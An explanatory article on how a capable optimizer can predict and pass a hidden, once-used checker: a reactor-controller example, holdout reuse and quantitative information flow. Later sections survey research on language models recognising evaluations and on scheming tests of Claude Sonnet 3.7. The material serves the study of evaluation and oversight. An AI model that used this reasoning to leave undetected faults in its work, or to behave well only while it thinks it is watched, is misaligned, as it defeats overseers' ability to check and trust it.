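# Capable optimizers predicting a hidden checker without querying it

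## What a secret check consulted once is meant to prevent

A hidden checker is a test that a developer hides from whatever is producing a design and uses at the end to decide whether to accept the result. Schools do this with exam papers, and machine learning researchers do it with test data. Anyone who can try answers on a test repeatedly can learn to pass it without acquiring what it is supposed to measure. The precaution matters more as AI systems take over the search for designs, such as programs, controllers, plans or other AI models, because a strong search for high scores tends to find designs that do well on the measure but badly at what the developer wanted. Keeping one measure in reserve and using it only once stops the search from learning anything about it, though a well-informed system can still guess.

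### A plant controller and two simulators

Suppose a company asks an AI system to design a controller for a chemical reactor, a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat. The controller is software that reads the temperatures in the tank and sets the valve that regulates cooling. The AI system cannot practise on the real tank, because a bad trial could ruin a batch or cause an accident. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes the usual substitute, a detailed dynamic model of the process, and warns that such models are often inexact or too complex to yield much data. The company gives the AI system a simulator that it may run any number of times, and keeps secret a second simulator written by a different team. It runs the finished controller once in the secret simulator, then installs it if the simulated tank stays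 within its limits and discards it otherwise.

The AI system in this story is the *searcher*, or optimizer, which looks for a design that scores well on some objective. The controller it submits is the *candidate*. The secret simulator and its pass mark together are the *checker*. The company wants a real tank that never overheats and still turns out good product. This is the *true requirement*, which the checker measures imperfectly. Both simulators are *world models*, simulations or mathematical descriptions of the world against which someone verifies a candidate's safety. A *query* is one use of the checker whose result the searcher sees. The company's single run is not a query, because the design is already finished and the searcher doesn't see the result. This is *one-shot secrecy*, and it is easily lost. If the company rejects the controller, tells the AI system so and asks for another,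 the run becomes a query.

The secret simulator addresses a common worry in control engineering, that a controller developed on a model will do worse on the real system. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, found that a poor model yields a controller that performs well in simulation and fails in physical experiments. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a controller learned offline for a chemical process can be suboptimal because the model and the real process differ, and proposes further tuning on data from the plant. *E2E-Fly* (2026) trains drone flight controllers in one simulator, VisFly, and runs them unmodified in another, AirSim, before any real flight. The second simulator isn't secret, but it is likewise meant in part to find biases specific to the training simulator.

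A check can find failures under conditions that training did not cover. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Its developers had reported 90.11% success on dry asphalt from one starting condition. The new test ran 1,152 simulated trials that varied the weather, the car's initial state and other settings that training had kept fixed. The car turned by the right amount in only 18.7% of the trials. The acceptance rate fell to 16.9% when the car also had to have stopped rotating and sliding by the time the controller handed back control. The trials also deliberately varied two of the controller's own switching thresholds, so these figures do not estimate how often the maneuver would fail on ordinary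 roads. Still, almost all of the drop came from the changed conditions, not the stricter criterion.

### How feedback spoils a checker

If the company let the searcher test each draft in the secret simulator and revise it after each verdict, some revisions would fix a real fault. Others would only move the fault to something the simulator doesn't model, for instance from a temperature it tracks to one it leaves out. Both kinds of revision can turn a fail into a pass, so a search for passing designs doesn't favor real fixes, and after enough rounds the verdict is only weak evidence about the tank.

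Statisticians know this problem from held-out data, the records an analyst sets aside to grade a finished model. Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions, shows contestants how each submission scores on a fixed hidden test set, then grades their best entries on another set that nobody has used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) report in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set, meaning that the entries have adapted to accidents of those records.

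The effect can be large even when there is nothing to learn. In a follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated records with 10,000 random attributes each and a label set by a fair coin toss. They used 10,000 records for training and held out another 10,000. No classifier can be expected to beat 50% on new data of this kind. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small in either. It then took the 500 with the strongest correlation in training and let them vote on the label. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out records. The analyst's only mistake was to use those records both to choose attributes and to grade the classifier.

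The same paper bounds how much the damage can grow. Suppose that for any single candidate fixed before the searcher sees results, a freshly drawn held-out set has at most a β chance of giving it a badly wrong score. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible histories of answers, and so at most 2^k candidates the searcher might submit next. The chance that the one it submits gets a badly wrong score is therefore at most 2^k × β.

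For an average score between 0 and 1 over n independent records, the chance of an error of τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). With 10,000 records and an error of four percentage points, β is about 2.5 × 10^(−14). Twenty answers raise the limit to roughly 3 in 100 million, still negligible. After 46 answers, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. One-shot secrecy keeps the number of answers at zero, so the limit stays at β.

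### Screening finished models and training against the test

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have debated the same distinction using simpler arithmetic. A laboratory has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce an aligned one. It also has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. The laboratory picks ideas at random and tests each model only after training is finished. Out of 1,000 finished models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these also pass. Screening therefore raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, but discards 82% of the models.

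If the laboratory uses the test in training, it penalises the model whenever the model fails. The example assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, slightly different weights would give one that is just as misaligned but passes. A small adjustment then removes the penalty, while making the model aligned would take a much larger one. Nearly every model ends up passing, and the aligned share probably stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule given the set-up, but the 10% is a judgement about the path training would take and does not follow from the numbers alone.

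The set-up also makes generous assumptions. If only 1% of the ideas worked, and aligned models were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, screening would raise the share of aligned models from 1% to 2% among those that pass. The calculation treats the ideas as independent draws, although ideas from one research community will often fail together. Laboratories also rarely draw at random. They look at how earlier models scored and choose the next idea accordingly, so their own decisions reintroduce feedback.

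A more basic reply is that measures used in training are already correlated with measures held back for validation. Hardly any training objective has exactly zero correlation with a test of alignment, so a test is almost never independent of training, even when it is kept secret. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the pass rate of aligned models over the pass rate of misaligned ones. For the screening laboratory that is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Training on the test pushes the ratio of pass rates towards 1, which makes the test useless as evidence, but it may also change the odds before the test. If training on the test produced aligned models 60% of the time and every model passed, 60% of the laboratory's passing models would be aligned, compared with 50% under screening.

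So the rule "never train on the test" does not hold in general, and the better policy depends on the test. Keeping the test secret also may not preserve the ratio of 9, because that ratio depends on how the models were trained as well as on the test. If ordinary training already rewards something similar to what the test checks, misaligned models will pass more than 10% of the time even though nobody trained on the test itself.

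### A held-out set that survives many queries

If a secret checker can be used only once, each new design needs a new one. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues describes a checker that can be used repeatedly, called the reusable holdout. The analyst has full access to the training data but reaches the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the gap is below a threshold with a little random noise added, the algorithm returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out figure with fresh noise and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

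Thresholdout adds noise because exact answers can reveal much of the data. Dwork and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed nearly all of a data set from exact answers to counting queries, with the number of queries proportional to the size of the data set. Thresholdout's answers satisfy differential privacy, which means that changing any single record barely changes the probability of any possible output. An analyst who sees only these answers therefore has little chance of fitting the next design to the quirks of particular records. The number of queries the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about the square of that size. On the coin-toss data, it reported the classifier's accuracy to within its threshold of four percentage points, and the spurious 63% disappeared.

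### Sampling error and design error

The guarantee for Thresholdout assumes that the held-out records are independent random draws from the population that matters. Under that assumption, the only thing that can go wrong is an unlucky draw, which is sampling error. Sampling error can also affect a simulated test of the plant's controller. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* uses as a case study a reactor whose feed temperature varies at random, following a normal distribution with mean 66 and variance 8. If the secret simulator draws feed temperatures this way, a weak controller may pass because the temperatures happened to be mild. More simulated time makes that less likely, and limits on feedback keep the searcher from tuning the controller to the particular temperatures drawn.

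Suppose instead that the secret simulator leaves out fouling, the buildup of deposits on cooling surfaces that slows heat removal. A million runs would all repeat the same mistake. The statistical guarantee would still hold, but the score would accurately estimate only how the controller performs in a tank that never fouls. Neither adding noise nor limiting queries reduces this design error.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues tried a looser score for the J-turn controller, based only on the car's final heading, and it ranked the worst setting as the best. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real smart-home devices. All 240 trials with lights passed in an advanced simulator, but a camera in the room recorded 42 failures lasting less than a second. Another simulator agreed with this one on every case they shared, so a separately built checker can miss the same faults.

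A searcher can foresee design errors more easily than sampling errors. Even if it knew all the chemistry and the exact distribution of feed temperatures, it could not tell which temperatures the simulator would draw, so β covers any candidate it might fix in advance. Design errors come from people, whose choices may be predictable. The team may have left out fouling because it develops slowly and is awkward to model, and a system trained on the engineering literature may well expect that omission without making a query, so k stays at zero. In the laboratory's arithmetic, if such foresight raised the share of misaligned models that pass the test from 10% to 60%, the aligned share of passing models would fall from 50% to 14%, even with the test kept secret and used only once.

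Predicting the checker's verdict does harm only where the checker departs from the true requirement. If the secret simulator matched the real tank in every respect that matters, predicting its verdict would mean predicting whether the tank overheats, and a controller designed to pass would be safe. Where the simulator and the tank differ, a searcher that predicts the verdict correctly can work out which faults it can leave in. Keeping the checker secret and consulting it only once, adding noise to its answers, and limiting the number of queries all restrict what the searcher learns from the checker. These measures may protect less against a searcher that can work out the answer beforehand.

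## How much a well-informed guess raises the chance of passing

With another team, another software supplier or a tighter deadline, the company would have ended up with a different secret simulator, one that simplified the tank in different ways. A searcher that knows how engineers usually build such models can estimate how many of the possible simulators would let a given fault through, without having seen the one in use. The mathematics for this kind of guess comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how well an attacker can exploit a secret before and after seeing a system's output. Researchers developed it for passwords, ballots and private data, but it applies to any secret that comes from a known range of possibilities.

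### Miss rates and prior vulnerability

The *population of plausible checkers* contains every checker that a developer in this position might have built. Write π(c) for the probability that the developer built checker c, so that these probabilities add up to 1. For a faulty candidate x, let g(x,c) be 1 if x passes c and 0 if c rejects it. The *miss rate* of x is then

θ(x) = Σ π(c) g(x,c),

where the sum runs over the whole population. If the candidate has just one fault, θ(x) is the share of plausible checkers that would fail to catch it, with likelier checkers counting for more.

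A searcher that knows nothing about checkers cannot tell which faults tend to pass. If it picks one at random, its chance of passing is the average of θ over the available faults. A searcher that knows the population of checkers can compute θ for each fault and choose the one with the highest value, so its chance of passing is the maximum of θ. This maximum is the check's *prior vulnerability*, the best chance any searcher can have before it sees a result.

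Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, defined vulnerability as the probability of a secret's most likely value, which is an attacker's best chance of guessing the secret exactly in one try. Smith assumed that the distribution of secrets is public. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, extended the idea to attackers with other goals. A gain function assigns a score to each combination of an attacker's action and a secret, so it can reward guessing part of the secret or a value close to it. The function g above is a gain function that equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection.

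With this payoff, the searcher does not need to know which checker it faces. Suppose that building a simulator involves twenty independent yes-or-no modeling choices, each equally likely to go either way, which makes over a million equally likely simulators. Suppose also that 5% of teams model fouling, whatever else they choose. A searcher guessing the exact simulator would be right less than once in a million tries, but a controller whose only fault appears when the tank fouls would pass 95% of the time.

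Smith also argues that Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits, is a poor guide to the chance that a single guess will be right. In a small version of Smith's example, the secret is a 16-bit number, with all values equally likely. One program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the last three bits. The first program looks slightly safer by Shannon's measure, because it leaves about 13.8 bits of uncertainty on average and the second leaves 13. But an attacker who sees the output can guess the number just over one time in 8 with the first program, and only one time in 8,192 with the second. A developer therefore cannot judge how hard a secret checker is to guess by counting the different checkers it might have been.

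### Three faults in the reactor controller

Suppose the AI system could finish the reactor controller in three ways, each of which gets more product out of the tank but has one fault. The first version lets the tank overheat when the feed arrives unusually hot, and 10% of plausible simulators miss this. The second works only if the cooling valve responds instantly, and 40% miss that. The third is safe only while the cooling surfaces are clean, and 95% miss that. These percentages are invented for illustration. The table gives the chance that each version passes one secret simulator, and the chance that it passes all five if the company draws five independently from the population.

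| Fault, or way of choosing it | One simulator | Five simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Hot feed | 10% | 0.001% |
| Slow valve | 40% | 1% |
| Fouling | 95% | 77% |
| Random choice among the three | 48% | 26% |
| Informed choice | 95% | 77% |

The extra simulators lower both searchers' chances of passing, but they help less against the informed searcher. With one simulator, the informed searcher is twice as likely to pass as the random one, and with five it is almost three times as likely. Repeated checking removes the faults that some simulators can detect, so the fouling fault makes up 66% of the randomly chosen faults that get past one simulator and 99% of those that get past all five.

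Six simulators would bring the chance of accepting the slow-valve fault below 1%, while the fouling fault would take 90. If every plausible simulator missed fouling, adding more would not help. The calculation also assumes that the five simulators are drawn independently. Simulators from teams that learned from the same textbooks or share code are probably more likely to miss the same faults, so using five of them would reduce the chance of accepting a fault by less than the table shows.

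The figure for the random searcher is less reliable than the one for the informed searcher, because real searches do not pick faults at random. If the simulator that the AI system practises on also leaves out fouling, ordinary optimization will tend to produce a controller that relies on clean surfaces, since nothing in training penalizes this. If the search ended up with the fouling fault 80% of the time and with each of the others 10% of the time, it would pass a single secret simulator 81% of the time without predicting anything. So a high pass rate for faulty designs is not in itself evidence that the searcher anticipated the check. Informed choice matters most when most checkers catch the faults that ordinary optimization tends to produce.

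### What one answer can add

*Leakage* is the amount by which the searcher's chance rises because of results it has seen. Suppose the company lets the AI system see one verdict on a draft before it submits the final controller. If checker c gives the answer y with probability P(y|c), and the searcher then submits whichever candidate has the best chance in light of y, its overall chance of passing is

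Σ_y max_x Σ_c π(c) P(y|c) g(x,c).

P(y|c) is never more than 1 and g is never negative, so deleting P(y|c) cannot make any term smaller. Each term then equals the maximum of θ, which is the prior vulnerability. There are only two possible answers, accept and reject, so one answer can at most double the prior vulnerability.

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, restate the general result from the 2012 paper, which they call the Miracle Theorem. It limits how much seeing an answer can multiply an attacker's expected gain. The limit is the sum, over all possible answers, of the highest probability of that answer under any secret. It holds for every distribution of secrets and every non-negative gain function, and it is lower when the answers are less reliable. In the paper's example, a medical test comes out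 positive for 90% of people with cancer and negative for 93% of people without it, so the limit is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83.

A searcher can achieve the doubling. For example, if there are three faults and a different 10% of simulators miss each one, with no overlap, the best chance of passing without feedback is 10%. With one verdict, the searcher can try a draft with the first fault and submit it again if it passes, or switch to the second fault if it fails. The chance of passing is then 20%, because 20% of simulators miss one of those two faults. The gain is much smaller in the reactor example. Trying the fouling fault first, and switching to the slow-valve fault if it fails, raises the chance of passing from 95% to 97% if simulators miss the two faults independently.

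*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) uses the logarithm of the largest multiplier, called maximal leakage. It shows that the leakage from a series of queries is at most the sum of the limits for each query, even when the searcher chooses each one based on earlier answers. Because these limits are logarithms, adding them means multiplying the limits on the multipliers, so after k yes-or-no answers the searcher's chance of passing is at most 2^k times the prior vulnerability. Dwork and colleagues found the same limit for held-out data, 2^k × β, with β in place of the prior vulnerability.

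The limit is tighter when the company simply keeps rejecting controllers and inviting new ones. Smith notes that an attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times the vulnerability, so the chance that one of m faulty controllers passes is at most m times the prior vulnerability. With a prior vulnerability of 1%, ten attempts have at most a 10% chance of success, while the general limit for the nine answers in between would allow 100%.

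The doubling limit requires that rejection carry no penalty and that gains be averaged in the ordinary way. With a penalty, gains and losses could nearly cancel out, and a single answer might then multiply the searcher's expected gain by any amount. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that leakage can exceed the limit when an attacker averages gains in other ways. The probability of passing is an ordinary average of zeros and ones, so the limit holds for it.

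### The starting value

Limits on queries cap the multiplier but don't change the starting value. Nor do methods such as the reusable holdout, which control how much each answer reveals. For sampling error in the earlier example of 10,000 held-out records, the starting value was so small that twenty answers hardly mattered. For the fouling fault, the starting value is 0.95, so the company has a serious problem even before the first answer.

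The value of doubling the chance of passing depends on the starting chance. The 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues considers a database with a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program that reveals one user's password. For an attacker who wants the whole database, the chance of guessing it rises from 2^(−10000) to 2^(−9990), which is still hopeless. For an attacker who needs only one password, no matter whose, the chance rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024. Likewise, one verdict could double a searcher's chance of passing from one in a million to two in a million, or from 40% to 80%.

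The multiplier is also easier for the company to limit than the starting value. As Esposito and colleagues note, maximal leakage depends on which secrets are possible and how the answers depend on them, but not on how likely each secret is. The company can therefore guarantee a limit on the multiplier just by counting the answers it releases. To guarantee a low starting value, it would have to know the miss rate of every fault the searcher might build in, including faults its engineers have never thought of. Fouling was probably one of these, since they left it out of the simulator.

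Even if the company keeps its checker secret, a searcher can learn what such models usually contain from textbooks, software manuals and published simulators. More specific information can narrow the population of simulators the checker might come from. For example, if the searcher knows which supplier built the simulator, the relevant miss rates are those among that supplier's simulators, which could be higher or lower than the general rates.

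Facts about something else can also help if they correlate with the secret. In an example from Dwork, someone who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. Alvim and colleagues, who repeat the example, prove that such indirect leakage cannot exceed the capacity of the channel it comes through, whatever the correlation. If the searcher learned only whether the same supplier's simulator had accepted another company's controller, that yes-or-no verdict could at most double its chance of passing. For a long technical manual, the limit is too high to be useful because the manual has so many possible contents.

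### When the searcher has the wrong picture

So far we have assumed that the informed searcher knows the true probabilities. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005), in *Belief in Information Flow*, argue that this assumes too much, because an attacker acts on beliefs that may be false. In their example, an attacker is 98% sure that a password is A because a usually reliable informant said so. The password is actually C, so the attacker will guess wrong.

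*Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, 2016) defines vulnerability as the true probability of the value that the attacker believes is most likely. In one example, four possible secrets have true probabilities of 49%, 1%, 49% and 1%. An attacker who believes that the secret is always the first or the third, with equal chances, is slightly wrong but still succeeds 49% of the time, which is the best possible. An attacker who puts 95% on the second secret succeeds only 1% of the time, while a blind guess would succeed 25% of the time.

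Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, make the same separation between belief and truth for any gain function, which covers the case of a checker. A searcher that assigns probability q(c) to each checker c submits the candidate x with the largest Σ q(c) g(x,c). Its real chance of passing is θ for that candidate, calculated with the true probabilities π(c). If several candidates tie for the largest sum, its chance of passing is the average of their miss rates.

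Suppose the AI system has learned mostly from old simulators that kept the feed temperature constant. It estimates that 90% of plausible simulators miss the hot-feed fault, 30% miss the slow-valve fault and 20% miss the fouling fault. It therefore chooses the hot-feed fault and passes 10% of the time, far below the 48% it would get by choosing at random. The choice depends only on which fault has the highest estimated miss rate. If the system instead estimated the three rates at 30%, 50% and 60%, all three estimates would be very inaccurate, but it would still choose the fouling fault and pass 95% of the time.

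Hamadou and colleagues prove that an attacker with a false belief never has a better chance of guessing a secret than one who knows the true distribution, and can do as badly as if it had guessed the least likely secret. They also show that beliefs make no difference when all secrets are equally likely. For a checker, this corresponds to every fault having the same miss rate. If plausible simulators missed each of the three faults 10% of the time, a searcher with perfect knowledge of the population would do no better than one that chose at random.

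Feedback helps a mistaken searcher much more than an informed one. Suppose again that simulators miss the three faults independently, and that the AI system with the outdated beliefs sees verdicts on its drafts. With no verdicts, it passes 10% of the time. With one, it learns whether the hot-feed fault passes and, if not, tries the slow-valve fault, which raises its chance to 46%. With two, it can also try the fouling fault if the others fail, which raises its chance to 97%. The first verdict more than quadruples the system's chance. The doubling limit still holds because it applies to the best possible chance before the verdict, which was 95%.

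Hamadou and colleagues find the same effect in one of their examples, where seeing a program's output raises a mistaken attacker's chance of success from 1% to about 51%. The output has only three possible values, so it could at most triple the chance for an attacker who knew the true distribution. Most of the mistaken attacker's gain therefore comes from correcting the false belief. Similarly, hiding the simulator's verdicts has a large effect on the AI system with outdated beliefs, which would otherwise discover its mistake, and little effect on one that already knows simulators tend to leave out fouling.

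These are averages, so a single case can differ. Soares and colleagues describe a health database in which the true answer to a question is no. A program reports the truth two times in three, but this time it reports yes. An observer who sees the report guesses wrong, while a second observer, who sees only a further scrambled version that happens to be no, guesses right. If yes and no are equally likely to be the true answer, the first observer is right 67% of the time over many runs and the second 58%. Likewise, a badly informed searcher can pass a company's particular simulator by luck.

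### What has to hold for prediction to work

The searcher needs to know the population well enough to put the right fault first. Its estimates of the miss rates can be inexact, as long as the errors don't change which fault comes first.

There also has to be a fault with a high miss rate. If the worst fault the searcher could build in got past only 10% of plausible simulators, even perfect knowledge would give the searcher only a 10% chance of passing. The fault also has to serve the searcher's objective. Otherwise, a search for high scores would not favor it, and it would make little difference even if no simulator could detect it.

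Finally, the searcher must be able to build a candidate with that fault and no other. If simulators miss faults independently, a controller with both the fouling and slow-valve faults passes only 38% of the time, and one with all three faults passes about 4% of the time. A controller with the fouling fault and ten minor faults, each of which 80% of simulators miss, passes only about 10% of the time. With two minor faults the chance is 61%, and with none it is 95%. A searcher that makes fewer accidental mistakes will therefore pass more often, even if it learns nothing new about checkers.

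## How language models recognize that they are being tested

The company in the reactor example told its AI system that a secret simulator would judge the controller. Developers usually don't tell a language model that it is being tested, because they want to see how it behaves when it believes the task is real, but models can often tell anyway. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which researchers call deployment. It matters most when the candidate is itself an AI model, because a model that recognizes a check can behave well until the check ends.

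*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognizing a test, saying that it is being tested, and acting on that recognition. A model can do any one of these without the others, so how much awareness researchers find depends on how they look for it.

### Asking, reading and probing

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the output would go to a user or a grader, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then measured each model's AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than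 a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures show what a model can do once someone has raised the question, but not whether the thought would have occurred to it in the middle of a task. The question may also make the model more suspicious. If suspicion rises equally for every transcript, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but it may rise more for ambiguous transcripts than for clear ones. Li and colleagues also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

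A less intrusive method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Usually a second model searches it for remarks that the task looks like a test. Models make these remarks without prompting, but their absence is weak evidence that a model is unaware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When AISI asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had dropped.

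Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple classifier that sorts prompts using a weighted sum of these numbers. In a common version, researchers average the activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that announce a real user. They then score new prompts by how far their activations lie in the resulting direction. A probe can detect information that the model never writes down, but it requires access to the model's internals. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

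Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probes of models' activations with what the models wrote about being tested. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe on the best layer separated tests from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. The models then answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, three times each, and a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The two measures agreed only weakly on which prompts showed awareness. Their rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than a random direction would give. Still, when Heidari and colleagues shifted the activations of four models towards the "test" side, the models mentioned tests more often, so the direction has some influence on what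 a model writes.

When the measures disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows what the model recognized. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this recognition visible. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests in its reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers. That rose to 94.3% when the researchers told the model in its instructions that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when they told it that it was not.

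The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten probes and two newer methods of reading a model's internals. The best reading from each approach had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 over four sets of prompts, and on one of those sets all three were close to chance. The symbol itself may partly explain these weak results. In one set of simulated office tasks it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the model had been told about the evaluation, so it evidently does not mark every case of recognition. Still, if a developer finds no sign of awareness in a model's activations, that is only weak evidence that the model is unaware of the test.

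### What gives a test away

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) sorts the cues that models use to recognize a test into four kinds. The first is formatting, such as multiple-choice options and stiff, impersonal questions. The second is plainly made-up details, such as mock websites or oversimplified variable names. Third, a model may remember a published benchmark from its training data. Fourth, it may reason that the request makes more sense as a test of some ability than as a real need.

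Researchers asked six small models to classify prompts as test or real use and to explain their answers. The models were Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Phi-3 Mini and Medium, and Llama-3 8B. Half of the 400 prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a standard collection for this purpose. The rest were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and real conversations from WildChat. A larger model sorted the explanations by the cues they cited. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and synthetic inputs made up over 90% of the reasons. In Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, they made up about 60%, while remembered benchmarks and reasoning about the situation made up about 35%.

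A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its answer, so the researchers also traced how much each word fragment in a prompt contributed to the answer in the two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of fragments accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, which fits the larger model drawing on more of the context. Rewriting prompts to remove the telltale wording changed the answer from "test" to "real use" in 56% of cases for Gemma 3 4B but only 40.5% for Gemma 3 12B. Disguising a test by tidying up its format will therefore probably work less well on larger models.

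Larger models still use format as a cue. Donnelly and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model printed its symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely on harmful requests designed to test its intentions. Models also weigh conflicting cues differently. Li and colleagues looked at transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional work, in which the task was lifelike but explicit signs pointed to an evaluation. GPT-5.4 more often relied on the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated the explicit signs as decisive.

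### Whether larger models are more aware

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size along a power law, which would allow forecasts for future models. They left out the Qwen family, whose results did not fit, because they thought those models had probably seen some benchmarks in training.

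Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen again and tested more sizes within each family. In two checks, Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test items. The table shows the results for two families. Half the items were tests, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
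|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

Qwen shows no steady trend, and Gemma 2 gets worse with size on both measures. The probe and the direct question also give different results for which Qwen models are most aware.

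*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) suggests that the published trends conflict because they depend on the wording used to build the probe. Building a probe requires wording that announces a test and wording that suggests ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and applied all 36 pairs to the same four Qwen 2.5 models. With the test wording fixed, changing the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between score and model size from −0.82 to +0.94. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, and both published trends fell within the range. Differences between the models accounted for just 0.8% of the variation in scores. The prompts used for scoring are also a problem, because the test items in that part of the Situational Awareness Dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so surface form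 alone largely separates them.

Probes therefore do not settle whether size increases awareness in open-weight models. Results from asking commercial models are more consistent. Li and colleagues found that each company's newest model scored highest, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, and training has its own effect. Heidari and colleagues followed the Olmo 3 models through successive training stages and could already detect the distinction between test and use after the first stage, in which a model learns only to predict text. The distinction became clearer after the models trained on example responses.

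### From Sonnet 3.7 to the system cards of 2026

In early 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 through scenarios that give a model a reason to scheme against its developers. According to Li and colleagues, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in up to a third of the runs, and in some cases also identified the purpose of the test. Models that wrote no reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but their behavior did not clearly suggest that they were unaware of being tested.

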